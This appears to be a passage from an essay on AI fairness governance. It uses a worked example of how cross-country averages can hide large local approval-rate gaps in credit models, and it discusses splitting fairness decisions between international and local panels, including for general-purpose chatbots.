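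Averages across countries can also hide harm. Suppose 90% of a model's creditworthy applicants live in one country, where the gap between two groups' approval rates is 2 percentage points. The other 10% live in a country where the gap is 20 points. If the groups are the same relative size in both countries, the overall gap is 3.8 points, and the supplier can report that the model meets a five-point tolerance, even though applicants in the second country would be right to object.

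A supplier could divide the decision between an international panel and local panels run by the banks that use its model. The international panel would set a few limits that apply everywhere, such as a ban on certain data and a duty to publish results by country. In each country, the bank's panel would choose the groups, the metric and the tolerance. The supplier would have to provide the test data and let each bank retrain the model or change its thresholds. This would cost more than one global consultation, and small countries might find no supplier willing to serve them.

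General-purpose chatbots make the division harder, because the same model may screen job applications and give medical advice. The public consultations by Anthropic and OpenAI could shape a model's general behaviour, but they couldn't settle what an employer in Nairobi owes its applicants. The employer has to convene the people affected, because it chooses the task and the data and acts on the model's output. But the developer decides what the employer can inspect and change, so a local panel can't alter anything the developer keeps closed.
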